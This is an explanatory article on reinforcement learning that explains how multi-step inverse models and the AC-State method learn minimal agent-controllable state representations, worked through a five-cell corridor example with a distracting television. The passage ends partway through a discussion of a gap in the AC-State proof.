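# Minimal State Representations That Keep Only What an Agent Can Control, and Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning

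## What is a state representation that keeps only what an agent can control?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns from the consequences of its actions. An agent that sees through a camera observes many things it cannot affect, such as the lighting, traffic outside the window, and people walking past. A control-endogenous state representation is a compressed description of an observation that keeps everything the agent can affect and everything that affects what its actions do, and drops the rest. "Controllable state" is a convenient short name but slightly inaccurate, because the description must also include some things the agent cannot move. Researchers want these descriptions because an agent that works with a few dozen states should need far less experience and planning than one that works with images.

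### States, observations and encoders

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. As Echchahed and Castro (2025) explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

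A camera gives the agent an observation, which is a grid of pixel values. The state behind the image is latent, meaning that the agent has to infer it. The encoder is the learned function that infers this latent state from an image. Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, such as a policy within 1% of the best one in 95 runs out of 100. With a small number of states, an agent can keep a table with one row for each state and action, and count the outcomes. It can't do this with raw images because it may never see the same image twice.

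### A corridor and a television

For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. It can move left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. A television beside the corridor shows one of 1,000 frames and changes frame at every step, whatever the agent does. The camera image shows both the agent's cell and the television frame, which gives 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 joint states, but the agent needs only five states, one per cell, to predict what its actions will do.

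The difference matters as soon as the agent starts learning. A table over cells has ten rows, and a few hundred random steps visit each row many times. A table over joint states has 10,000 rows, so after 10,000 steps the agent has visited each row only once on average. It also can't apply "right from cell 2 leads to cell 3" from one frame to another, because the table stores that fact as 1,000 separate entries. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) tested a similar set-up with a real robot arm in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. The arm moved among nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys in view of the camera.

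*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways an encoder can fail. Under-abstraction splits one controllable state into many because irrelevant details differ. In the corridor, an under-abstracting encoder might produce 1,000 copies of cell 3, one per frame. (The paper's example is an agent walking past a pond in a park, with a separate latent state for each arrangement of ducks and passers-by.) Over-abstraction merges controllable states that the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose the encoder gives cells 2 and 4 the same latent state. The action "right" then leads sometimes to cell 3 and sometimes to cell 5, and the agent can't predict which from the latent state. If the task is to reach cell 3, the agent should go right from cell 2 and left from cell 4, and no policy that reads only the merged state can do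 both.

Under-abstraction increases the amount of data an agent needs. An agent with 5,000 states can still learn the corridor, but slowly. Over-abstraction limits how well the agent can perform, even with more data. Echchahed and Castro make the same point about representations in general, that too much information slows learning while too little prevents the agent from ever reaching the optimal policy.

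### The exogenous block MDP

The formal model builds on the block MDP, which Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019). In a block MDP, the agent's observations come from a small number of latent states. Each latent state has its own block of possible observations, and the blocks don't overlap, so a perfect decoder could identify the latent state from any observation. The agent doesn't have this decoder at the start. Once it has learned a good one, the task can be treated as an ordinary tabular problem over the latent states, as the sample-complexity survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

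Block MDPs handle visual noise well as long as the noise is independent at each step. If the television showed frames chosen independently of one another, the corridor would be a block MDP with five latent states, and the frame would affect only how each state looks. But when the television plays a programme, frame 18 tends to follow frame 17. The current frame then carries information about the next image, so the latent state has to include it, which brings back all 5,000 states. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) explain in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* that a block MDP can represent time-correlated noise only in the latent state, and that sample complexity typically grows with the number of latent states.

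Efroni and colleagues introduced the exogenous block MDP (Ex-BMDP) to give that noise a place of its own. The latent state splits into two parts, $z = (s, e)$, where $s$ is the controllable state and $e$ is the exogenous state. The two parts start out independently of each other, and they evolve independently too:

$$\Pr(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = T_s(s' \mid s, a) \times T_e(e' \mid e).$$

Here $T_s$ and $T_e$ give the transition probabilities of the two parts, and the action $a$ appears only in $T_s$. Neither part affects the other's next state. An emission function produces the image from both, $x \sim q(\cdot \mid s, e)$. The block assumption still holds, so each image can come from only one pair $(s, e)$. Some function $\phi^*$ therefore maps every image to its controllable state, and the encoder should learn this function. In the corridor, $s$ is the cell, $e$ is the frame, and $\phi^*$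 maps the image to the agent's position. The set of controllable states must be finite, but the set of exogenous states can be arbitrarily large.

Separating the controllable state from the exogenous state can reduce the number of policies an agent has to learn. To prepare for any future task, an agent must first know how to reach every state, and in a block MDP with 5,000 latent states that may take 5,000 policies. Efroni and colleagues prove that in an Ex-BMDP, policies that reach each controllable state while ignoring the exogenous state cover the joint states as well as any policies can, so the corridor agent needs five policies. Their stated goal was to learn from an amount of data that scales only with the size of the controllable state space.

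The block assumption is a real restriction. If a pillar hid cells 2 and 3 from the camera, the same image could come from either cell, and no encoder that works from single images could separate them. The assumption also requires that the exogenous state be recoverable from the image, but this part matters less. Levine and colleagues drop it, using the example of a noisy television that the agent can turn on and off. In the corridor, the switch's position would become part of the controllable state, making ten states in all. While the screen is dark, the programme runs on unseen, so the current frame can't be recovered from the image, but the agent doesn't need it.

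Lamb and colleagues use video games to suggest why $s$ may be small in problems people care about. A game consists of an engine that takes the player's input and updates the game state, plus graphics and sound, which take up nearly all the space. When the 1993 game *Link's Awakening* was remade in 2019 with similar gameplay and new graphics, its size grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB, a factor of about 725. The analogy is only suggestive, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a small finite $s$ stops being plausible for an arm with many joints or a robot that handles several objects at once, because the number of controllable states multiplies with every joint and object.

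### Why "only what it can control" is too loose

Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 opens and shuts on alternate steps, whatever the agent does. Taken literally, "keep only what the agent can control" means the encoder should discard the door along with the television. But then moving right from cell 3 sometimes leads to cell 4 and sometimes leaves the agent in place, so the agent again has an over-abstracted state from which it can't predict the effect of its own actions.

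Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, give the cleanest statement of what is going on. They split the full state into a controllable part $y$, a part $w$ that the agent cannot control but that affects $y$, and an irrelevant part $e$:

$$p(y', w', e' \mid y, w, e, a) = p(y' \mid y, w, a)\; p(w' \mid w)\; p(e' \mid e).$$

Only the factor for $y$ contains the action, but it also contains $w$, so the state has to keep $w$. In the corridor, $y$ is the cell, $w$ is the door and $e$ is the television frame. The controllable state in the Ex-BMDP sense is the pair $(y, w)$, so the corridor with a door has 5 × 2 = 10 states. Lamb and colleagues likewise said that the state should include what the agent can control, such as an object on the table that the arm can move, and what affects its control, such as an obstacle that blocks the arm. They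 call an aspect of the world exogenous only if it can never interact with the agent.

An obstacle needs its own variable in the state only if it can change. The corridor's end walls never move, so the transition function can account for them by always mapping a left move from cell 1 back to cell 1. An object's appearance doesn't show whether it belongs in the state. Lamb and colleagues mention a divided freeway, where the cars across the divider are irrelevant to the driver even if they are vivid on camera. Without the divider, the driver would have to represent those same cars, even if they drove in the same way.

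Irrelevant parts of what the agent sees can also depend on $w$. For example, a lamp that lights up one step after the door opens is irrelevant if it affects nothing. Bastankhah and colleagues cover this case in an extension that replaces $p(e' \mid e)$ with $p(e' \mid e, w)$, and their results still hold under a mild extra assumption.

Current work still uses these names loosely, so the equations are a better guide than the labels. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which trains a world model (a learned simulator of how the environment changes) without reconstructing pixels, adopts the Ex-BMDP and divides the state into a "controllable" and an "uncontrollable" part. It requires the uncontrollable part to evolve entirely separately from the controllable one. The door does not meet that requirement, so it would have to go into the "controllable" part even though no action affects it.

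### What "minimal" means

The Ex-BMDP equation alone allows $s$ to include things the agent can't control. For example, $s$ could contain all 5,000 joint states of the plain corridor, while $e$ has a single constant value. The factorisation would still hold, but the television would still be in $s$. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) discusses this kind of trivial encoder, $\phi(x) = x$, and calls instead for a minimal-state encoder, which belongs to a valid factorisation and has as few controllable states as possible. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), a study of models that infer actions from video, likewise describes $s$ as the minimal information needed to control the agent.

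Minimising $s$ cannot reduce the corridor to fewer than five states, because any visible information left out of $s$ must be in $e$. The cell number can't be in $e$, since the agent's actions change it and nothing in $e$ may depend on actions. The definition therefore rules out over-abstraction on its own, while minimality is needed to prevent under-abstraction.

Minimal in this sense doesn't mean smallest for a given job. An agent whose only task is to reach cell 5 should go right from everywhere, and for that a single state would do. The controllable state is larger because its definition contains no reward at all; it has to serve whatever task comes along later. (Tasks whose reward depends on the television are a separate difficulty.)

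The minimal state is not always unique. Levine and colleagues show this with a small system that has two controllable states, $a$ and $b$, two exogenous states, 0 and 1, and two actions, Stay and Move. The exogenous bit flips at every step. The obvious encoder groups the four observations by letter, $\{a0, a1\}$ and $\{b0, b1\}$, so that Move switches groups and Stay doesn't. Another valid encoder groups them as $\{a0, b1\}$ and $\{a1, b0\}$. From $a0$, Stay leads to $a1$, which is in the other group, and Move leads to $b1$, which is in the same group. The other three observations behave the same way, so Stay now switches groups and Move doesn't. There are still two states, and the dynamics are still deterministic. This works only because the bit is perfectly predictable. If it flipped at random, the regrouped states would no longer evolve deterministically. The example shows that a system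 can have more than one smallest valid encoder, so an algorithm can only hope to find one of them, rather than the single true controllable state that earlier theory assumed.

The original definition also requires $s$ and $e$ to be independent at the start, but Levine and colleagues reject that requirement. They construct a system with ten observations in which both parts run in cycles of the same length and the starting point fixes how the cycles line up. Requiring an independent start forces the trivial encoder with ten states, while dropping the requirement allows an encoder with five. They argue that the agent has no control over the extra distinctions in the ten-state encoder, which seems right because no later action can change how the cycles line up.

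### Where the idea came from

The idea predates its formal definition. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) borrowed it from developmental psychology, where contingency awareness is an infant's recognition that some of what it perceives depends on what it does. The paper defined the contingent region of a game screen as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on the agent's next action, and trained classifiers to find it. In the corridor example, that region is roughly the agent and the cells it could step into. It correctly leaves out the television, but it also leaves out the door. The paper used the region to add features, combining the avatar's estimated position with an existing description of the screen, and removed nothing. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied the idea to deep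 networks and achieved the best score at the time on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its rare rewards.

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, moved from pixels to learned features. They paired each latent feature $f_k$ with its own policy and rewarded the pair for selectivity, the expected value of

$$\frac{|f_k(s') - f_k(s)|}{\sum_{j} |f_{j}(s') - f_{j}(s)|},$$

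which reaches its maximum of 1 when an action changes that feature and no other. In a toy world where four actions push a small square around, the features came to match the square's horizontal and vertical position. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) developed the approach further. But the 2017 objective also contained an autoencoder, a network that has to rebuild its input from the latent features, and an autoencoder with a television in view has every reason to encode the television.

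Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) introduced exogenous state variables in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example was a cellular phone network, where an operator tunes parameters to prevent low bandwidth for users while customer demand and the weather change regardless of what the operator does. They call a part of the state exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value. This definition is broader than the Ex-BMDP's because exogenous variables may still influence everything else. The corridor's door is exogenous under this definition. Their method removes the exogenous part of the reward because it adds noise to learning, but the best policy for the remaining reward may still depend on the exogenous variables.

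Efroni and colleagues then tightened the definition so that the agent could ignore the exogenous state entirely. They also combined it with the block MDP, so the agent no longer needed a list of variables in advance. Their algorithm recovers the controllable state from images using a generalised inverse model, which predicts the sequence of actions that led to each image.

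## How can predicting the agent's own actions reveal that state?

An encoder needs a training signal, but the agent isn't told which cell it is in. It has only its camera images and a record of its actions. It could learn by predicting the next image from the current image and the action, but in the corridor most of what changes between images is the television. An inverse model avoids this problem by predicting which action the agent took, given one image from before the action and one from after it. This is an ordinary classification problem, and the agent's record of its actions supplies the labels. In the corridor, the agent's two positions are usually enough to identify the action, and the television frames are irrelevant to it.

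### Why the television cancels out

From here on, we number the corridor's cells 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose the agent sees image $x$, takes action $a$, keeps acting, and sees image $x'$ $k$ steps after $x$. The images come from states $(s, e)$ and $(s', e')$, where $s$ is the cell and $e$ is the frame. The best possible predictor would output $P(a \mid x, x', k)$, the true probability of each first action given both images and $k$. This probability depends only on $s$, $s'$ and $k$ if the agent follows an endogenous policy, which gives each action the same probability in any two images that show the same controllable state. Uniformly random actions qualify, and so does any sequence of actions fixed in advance, as Efroni and colleagues point out.

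The proof in Lamb and colleagues starts from Bayes' theorem, which replaces the question "how likely is this action, given where the agent ended up?" with "how likely was the agent to end up here, given this action?":

$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{P(x' \mid x, a, k)\,\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b} P(x' \mid x, b, k)\,\pi(b \mid x)}.$$

The sum runs over every action $b$ the agent could have taken. Because the policy is endogenous, $\pi(a \mid x)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the starting frame disappears from the policy terms. The probability of the later image then splits into three factors:

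$$P(x' \mid x, a, k) = q(x' \mid s', e')\; P(s' \mid s, a, k)\; P(e' \mid e, k).$$

These are the probability that cell $s'$ and frame $e'$ together produce the image $x'$, the probability that the agent gets from $s$ to $s'$, and the probability that the television gets from $e$ to $e'$. Only the agent's factor depends on the action. The image and television factors appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel:

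$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a, k)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(s' \mid s, b, k)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

For example, suppose the agent acts at random, starts in cell 2, and is back there two steps later. It went either left and back or right and back, and after either first move it had a 1/2 chance of returning. If the television had a 90% chance of getting from the first frame to the last, multiplying the two chances gives 0.45 for both left and right, so each first action has probability 1/2. If the television had only a 0.1% chance, both products are 0.0005 and each action still has probability 1/2, because the television's chance is the same whichever way the agent went.

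The proof uses the condition on the policy a second time in the three-way split, which also covers the actions between the first step and the last. If those actions depended on the television, the agent's path and the programme would no longer be independent.

The condition is essential. Suppose the agent goes right whenever the television screen is bright and left whenever it is dark. The brightness of the first image then determines the first action for every $k$, so an encoder with just two codes, bright and dark, would predict that action perfectly. Training would therefore keep the screen's brightness and discard the agent's position.

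Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct a subtler case. A hidden variable influences both the agent's action and a distractor, while the action moves a state variable with some noise. The distractor can then carry more information about the action than the state variable does, even though the action has no effect on it. Randomising the action breaks the link between the action and the distractor. They criticise earlier methods of handling exogenous noise for relying on passively observed trajectories, and Bastankhah and colleagues likewise object that inverse-model guarantees assume data from policies that already ignore what the agent can't control. Both criticisms are serious for recordings of a human driver or a trained policy, whose actions may respond to many things in view. They are much weaker when the agent collects its own data with uniformly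 random actions, because this is the intervention that Liu and colleagues recommend.

### The one-step inverse model

The simplest version sets $k = 1$ and predicts the action between two consecutive observations. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this one-step inverse model to help agents explore when rewards are rare. Their agent earned an extra reward whenever it failed to predict what would happen next. If it had to predict pixels, it could keep earning reward by watching white noise on a television, because the noise is unpredictable. Pathak and colleagues therefore measured the prediction error in a learned feature space.

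Their network encodes each image as a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and passes two consecutive vectors to a classifier $g$. Training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1}))\right],$$

which is zero when the classifier always gives the correct action probability 1. A separate forward model predicts $\phi(x_{t+1})$ from $\phi(x_t)$ and $a_t$, and its squared error supplies the curiosity reward.

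Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle someone else is driving, but not things like leaves moving in a breeze. They argued that the network "has no incentive" to represent whatever doesn't affect the agent.

The argument about the leaves holds, but one-step prediction doesn't guarantee that the features include everything that affects the agent. For example, the door that opens and shuts on alternate steps is between cells 2 and 3 under the new numbering. If the agent tries to go right from cell 2 while the door is shut, it stays in cell 2. A left move would have taken it to cell 1, so its positions before and after the step show that it tried to go right. The same reasoning applies on the other side of the door. A one-step inverse model can therefore predict every action perfectly without representing the door.

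### Three codes for five cells

One-step prediction can also lose part of the agent's own position. Remove the door again and encode each cell by its number modulo 3, meaning the remainder after division by 3. Cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 then get the codes 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. The corridor allows ten moves, counting the two that run into a wall, and they produce eight different pairs of codes:

| Code before → code after | Moves that produce it | Action |
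|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | cell 0 into the wall | left |
| 0 → 1 | cell 0 to 1, cell 3 to 4 | right |
| 0 → 2 | cell 3 to 2 | left |
| 1 → 0 | cell 1 to 0, cell 4 to 3 | left |
| 1 → 1 | cell 4 into the wall | right |
| 1 → 2 | cell 1 to 2 | right |
| 2 → 0 | cell 2 to 3 | right |
| 2 → 1 | cell 2 to 1 | left |

No pair appears with two different actions, so a classifier given only these codes predicts every action with certainty, and its loss is zero, the lowest possible value. But the encoder has merged cell 0 with cell 3 and cell 1 with cell 4. Lamb and colleagues give a similar example with six states in a ring, where three codes suffice and opposite states merge. They also saw such mergers on their real robot arm.

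Efroni and colleagues explain that this happens because a one-step inverse model only has to distinguish two states if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The agent can enter cell 0 only from cells 0 and 1, and cell 3 only from cells 2 and 4, so no training example requires the model to distinguish cell 0 from cell 3. The same is true of cells 1 and 4.

Asking for a smaller encoder makes this worse. From each cell, left and right lead to different cells, and those two cells need different codes. So 0 must differ from 1, 0 from 2, 1 from 3, 2 from 4, and 3 from 4. These requirements link the cells in a ring, 0–1–3–4–2–0. Two codes can't alternate around a ring of five, so the minimum is three. The smallest encoder with a perfect one-step score therefore merges some of the five cells.

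This over-abstraction can make the agent misjudge whether it has reached its goal. If the goal is cell 4, which shares code 1 with cell 1, the agent will appear to have arrived when it is in cell 1. Over-abstraction also hurts exploration. Efroni and colleagues construct a fully deterministic system in which one latent state merges two real states. An algorithm that learns one policy per latent state therefore learns to reach only one of the two.

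Adding reward prediction doesn't necessarily help. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives a counterexample in which two states have the same reward but need different actions to reach the next one. The same problem occurs in the corridor if only cell 2 gives a reward. Cells 0 and 3 both give none, so reward prediction doesn't separate them, but the agent should go right from cell 0 and left from cell 3.

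Researchers still use one-step inverse models despite these counterexamples. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), for instance, trains with a one-step inverse loss and explicitly claims none of the guarantees proved for longer horizons.

### Looking two steps ahead

A multi-step inverse model takes two observations several steps apart and predicts the first action taken between them. In *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, Hutter and Hansen (2022) asked how far a one-step inverse model and a policy together determine the multi-step ones. In the corridor, training on two steps directly supplies the information missing from one step.

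From cell 1, moving left twice ends in cell 0, because the second move hits the wall, and moving right twice ends in cell 3. Left-right and right-left both return to cell 1. So the first action must have been left if a two-step trip from cell 1 ends in cell 0, and right if it ends in cell 3. If an encoder gives cells 0 and 3 the same code, the classifier has to give the same answer for both trips, so its answers can't be both certain and correct for the two trips.

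The other merged pair separates in the same way. From cell 3, left-left ends in cell 1, and right-right bumps into a wall and ends in cell 4, so the first action is left for trips that end in cell 1 and right for trips that end in cell 4. Checking the remaining starting cells shows that two-step trips separate all ten pairs of cells, so any encoder that achieves the lowest possible two-step loss must use at least five codes.

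With random actions, the agent spends equal time in every cell, and half of its two-step trips end in a cell it could have reached with either first action. With five codes, even the best predictor can only guess the first action on those trips, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. The modulo-3 codes merge cells, which raises the lowest achievable loss to about 0.78 bits. Training therefore favors the encoder with five codes, even though its loss can't reach zero.

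The classifier also needs $k$ as an input. If the agent starts and ends in cell 0, its first action must have been left when $k = 1$, but left and right are equally likely when $k = 2$.

Longer horizons also make the door useful to the predictor. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 and is in cell 3 three steps later. If the door was shut at the start, the agent must have bumped into it, gone through on the second step, and then bumped into the closed door from the other side, so its first action was "right". If the door was open at the start, the agent could have gone through on the first step, continued to cell 4 and come back, or it could have gone left, returned, and gone through on the third step. The first action is then equally likely to be "right" or "left", so a predictor given the door's initial state does better than one without it. The television never helps the predictor, because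 the Bayes argument applies for every $k$.

Predicting only the first action of a long trip still makes use of the later actions, because every step in the data can serve as the start of another training example. The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, by contrast, predicts whole paths, but it requires the agent to begin every episode from nearly the same controllable state. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) predicts the entire action sequence from the first and last latent states. Predicting only the first action from a pair of observations lets the agent learn from one long, uninterrupted run.

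### The AC-State objective

Lamb and colleagues turned multi-step prediction into a method called AC-State, short for Agent Control-Endogenous State. The encoder $f$ maps each image to one of a finite number of codes. For a starting time $t$ and a gap of $k$ steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f; t, k) = -\log P\left(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k\right).$$

A neural network trained together with the encoder supplies the probability $P$. The method picks $k$ uniformly between 1 and a maximum $K$, and the full objective chooses the encoder in two stages:

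$$G = \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,k}\left[\mathcal{L}(f; t, k)\right], \qquad \hat{f} \in \arg\min_{f \in G}\; |\mathrm{Range}(f)|.$$

The method first finds the set $G$ of all encoders that predict the actions as well as possible, then chooses one from $G$ that uses the fewest codes. In the corridor with $K = 2$, the modulo-3 encoder fails at the first stage because its two-step loss is too high. The encoder with one code per cell passes, and no encoder with fewer codes does.

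Action prediction guards against over-abstraction, because merging cells that the predictor needs to distinguish raises the loss. The second stage is needed to guard against under-abstraction. Without it, the encoder could copy the image, $f(x) = x$, and the classifier could work out both positions from the copy and predict the action as accurately as possible. An encoder that keeps all 5,000 combinations of cell and frame has the same loss as the five-code encoder, so minimizing the loss alone doesn't favor the smaller one.

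The gap in Pathak and colleagues' argument is that the lack of an incentive to represent the television does not give a network an incentive to remove it. With limited data, keeping it may even lower the training loss, because a classifier can memorise which action happened to accompany an unusual frame.

The order of the stages also matters, because choosing the smallest encoder first would select one that gives every image the same code. Lamb and colleagues proved that the two-stage choice recovers the controllable state under certain conditions, but Levine and colleagues later found exceptions and added a forward model to handle them.

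### How a bottleneck removes what prediction does not need

A computer can't list every encoder that minimises the loss and then count codes. Lamb and colleagues approximate the two-stage choice by adding penalties to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f; t, k) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}}(f, x_t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}}(f, x_{t+k}).$$

The bottleneck first passes the encoder's output through a variational information bottleneck, which limits how much information it carries, and then through vector quantisation, which turns it into one of a fixed list of codes.

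Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, developed the first part for general prediction problems. They start from the same difficulty with copying: if informativeness about the target is the only criterion, the input itself is always a best representation. They therefore maximise

$$I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(Z; X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ is its representation, $Y$ is the target, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The number $\beta$ sets the price of keeping information about the input. In the corridor, if all cells and frames are equally common, the cell takes about 2.3 bits to specify and the frame takes about 10 more. Those 10 bits add to the cost and do nothing for action prediction.

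Mutual information is hard to calculate for images, so Alemi and colleagues use a bound that a network can compute. For each image, their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution and draws $Z$ at random from it. The penalty is

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\,\right],$$

which measures how far this distribution lies from a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$. If the encoder outputs the reference distribution for every image, the penalty is zero and $Z$ reveals nothing. To pass on the agent's cell, the encoder must produce distributions that differ from cell to cell, and each difference costs something. Averaged over images and without the factor $\beta$, the penalty is an upper bound on $I(Z; X)$, so training that lowers it also limits the information that gets through.

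Too large a penalty also removes useful information. When Alemi and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01. At that point $Z$ carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. A bottleneck that is too strict could merge the corridor's cells in the same way, even with a multi-step loss. The two-stage objective rules this out by putting prediction first, but the sum of losses trades prediction against compression, so it doesn't rule this out. Lamb and colleagues report that they didn't need to adjust the weights in practice.

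The second part comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). The network keeps a codebook, a list of $M$ learned vectors, and replaces the encoder's output $u$ with the nearest vector, $c$. Every image therefore gets one of at most $M$ codes. If the encoder's outputs for two images of cell 3 with different frames have the same nearest vector, the classifier receives the same code for both and can't tell the frames apart.

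This replacement creates a problem for training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which describe how a small change in each quantity would affect the loss. A small change in $u$ usually leaves the nearest vector the same, so the true gradient is zero and the encoder would learn nothing. Van den Oord and colleagues calculate the gradient at the chosen vector and copy it straight to the encoder's output, as if the replacement hadn't happened. They also add two terms to the loss:

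$$\|\mathrm{sg}[u] - c\|^2 + \beta\,\|u - \mathrm{sg}[c]\|^2.$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", tells the training procedure to treat the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term moves the codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the vector it has chosen. (This $\beta$ is a separate setting from the one in the variational bottleneck. Results hardly changed for values from 0.1 to 2.0.)

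Van den Oord and colleagues originally used the codes to reconstruct the image, so the codes would have to describe the television. AC-State uses the same kind of codebook but replaces image reconstruction with action prediction. Lamb and colleagues say that either bottleneck could work on its own, but adding the variational one made it easier to find a small set of codes.

The codebook limits how many codes the encoder can use but does not force it to use as few as possible, and in practice some spare codes help. In a maze with 68 true states, the error in the learned transitions was 25.4% with 50 available codes and zero with 80.

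### Collecting the data and training

In the basic version of AC-State, the agent takes a uniformly random action at each step and stores the images and actions in order. Each round of training picks a random time $t$ and a random gap $k$, encodes $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$, and predicts $a_t$. It adds the bottleneck penalties to the prediction error and adjusts the networks to reduce the total. The agent needs no reward, demonstrations or resets to a starting position.

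Once the encoder is ready, the agent applies it to every stored image and counts how often each code and action led to each next code. In the corridor, a correct encoder gives the ten-row table, with one outcome in each row. The code names are arbitrary, so cell 0 might be code 17, but this doesn't affect planning.

Random actions always satisfy the endogenous-policy condition, but they may explore badly, and the data must include every controllable state and every action from it. Lamb and colleagues consider a maze in which a third of all actions send the agent back to the start. The chance of taking $N$ random steps without a reset is $(2/3)^N$, or about one in 3,300 for 20 steps. A random agent would rarely get far from the start, and the encoder can't learn to distinguish places that never appear in its data.

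Their second version therefore uses the partly trained encoder to explore. It learns as it goes and repeats these steps:

1. Encode the latest images and add the latest transition to the table of counts.
2. Choose a goal among the codes that the table shows to be reachable, favouring rare ones. A code seen 10 times is ten times as likely to become the goal as one seen 100 times.
3. Take one uniformly random action.
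4. Find the shortest route to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network, and follow it, encoding each new image along the way to check the agent's position.
5. When the time allotted to the trip runs out, choose a new goal.

Training continues throughout, but the classifier predicts only the random action at the start of each trip, using later images from the same trip as $x_{t+k}$. The planned actions depend on the encoder's codes, so they may depend on the television if the encoder still responds to it, whereas the random action can't.

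This precaution solves only part of the problem, because the Bayes argument also requires the later actions in the trip not to depend on the television, and the planner chooses those actions from the same imperfect codes. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the endogenous-policy condition may not always hold in practice for this reason. Encoder errors can also make a deterministic world look random in the table, because one code may lead to different next codes. The researchers therefore use versions of the goal search and planning methods that allow for uncertain outcomes. The risk is probably greatest early in training, when the agent plans with its least accurate encoder.

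## When is the correct state guaranteed to be recovered?

Lamb and colleagues tried to prove that, with unlimited data, AC-State recovers the controllable state under five conditions. The controllable state must take finitely many values, and its dynamics must be deterministic. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The data must cover every state and action, and they must come from an endogenous policy. But these conditions are not enough, because the proof has a gap. Closing it requires a longer prediction horizon and, for some systems, an extra term in the loss.

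### The AC-State theorem

An encoder sorts images into groups, one group per code. A grouping fits the multi-step inverse models if images in the same group always lead to the same prediction:

$$f(x'_1) = f(x'_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \mid x, x'_1, k) = P(a \mid x, x'_2, k).$$

This must hold for every action $a$, every starting image $x$ and every gap $k$ from 1 to $D$. The diameter $D$ is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. In the corridor, with cells numbered 0 to 4, $D$ is 4. The comparison applies only where both later images can occur exactly $k$ steps after $x$.

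The Bayes argument shows that the true grouping, with one group per controllable state, fits the inverse models. According to the theorem, no coarser grouping does, so an encoder that merges any two controllable states would predict some actions less well. Together, these results would mean that the smallest encoder with the lowest possible loss is always the correct one.

The proof uses induction on the number of steps, $h$, to show that inverse models with gaps of up to $h$ can separate any two states that the agent can reach from the same start in exactly $h$ steps.

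For $h = 1$ this follows from determinism. Each action leads to one next state, so if two actions lead to different states, the final state shows which of the two actions the agent took.

Suppose the claim holds for $h$, and let $u$ and $v$ be two states that the agent can reach from the same start in exactly $h + 1$ steps. If some first action can lead to $u$ but not to $v$, that action has a positive probability when the trip ends in $u$ and zero probability when it ends in $v$, so the inverse model with gap $h + 1$ separates them. In the corridor, for example, a two-step trip from cell 1 can begin with "left" if it ends in cell 0 but not if it ends in cell 3. If instead every first action that can lead to one state can also lead to the other, both states can be reached in exactly $h$ steps from some neighbour of the start, and the claim for $h$ already separates them.

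Lamb and colleagues set $h = D$ and conclude that the inverse models separate all states, because the agent can reach every state within $D$ steps.

### "At most" is not "exactly"

Levine and colleagues found the mistake in that last step. The diameter guarantees that the agent can reach each state in at most $D$ steps, but the induction compares states that the agent can reach in exactly the same number of steps.

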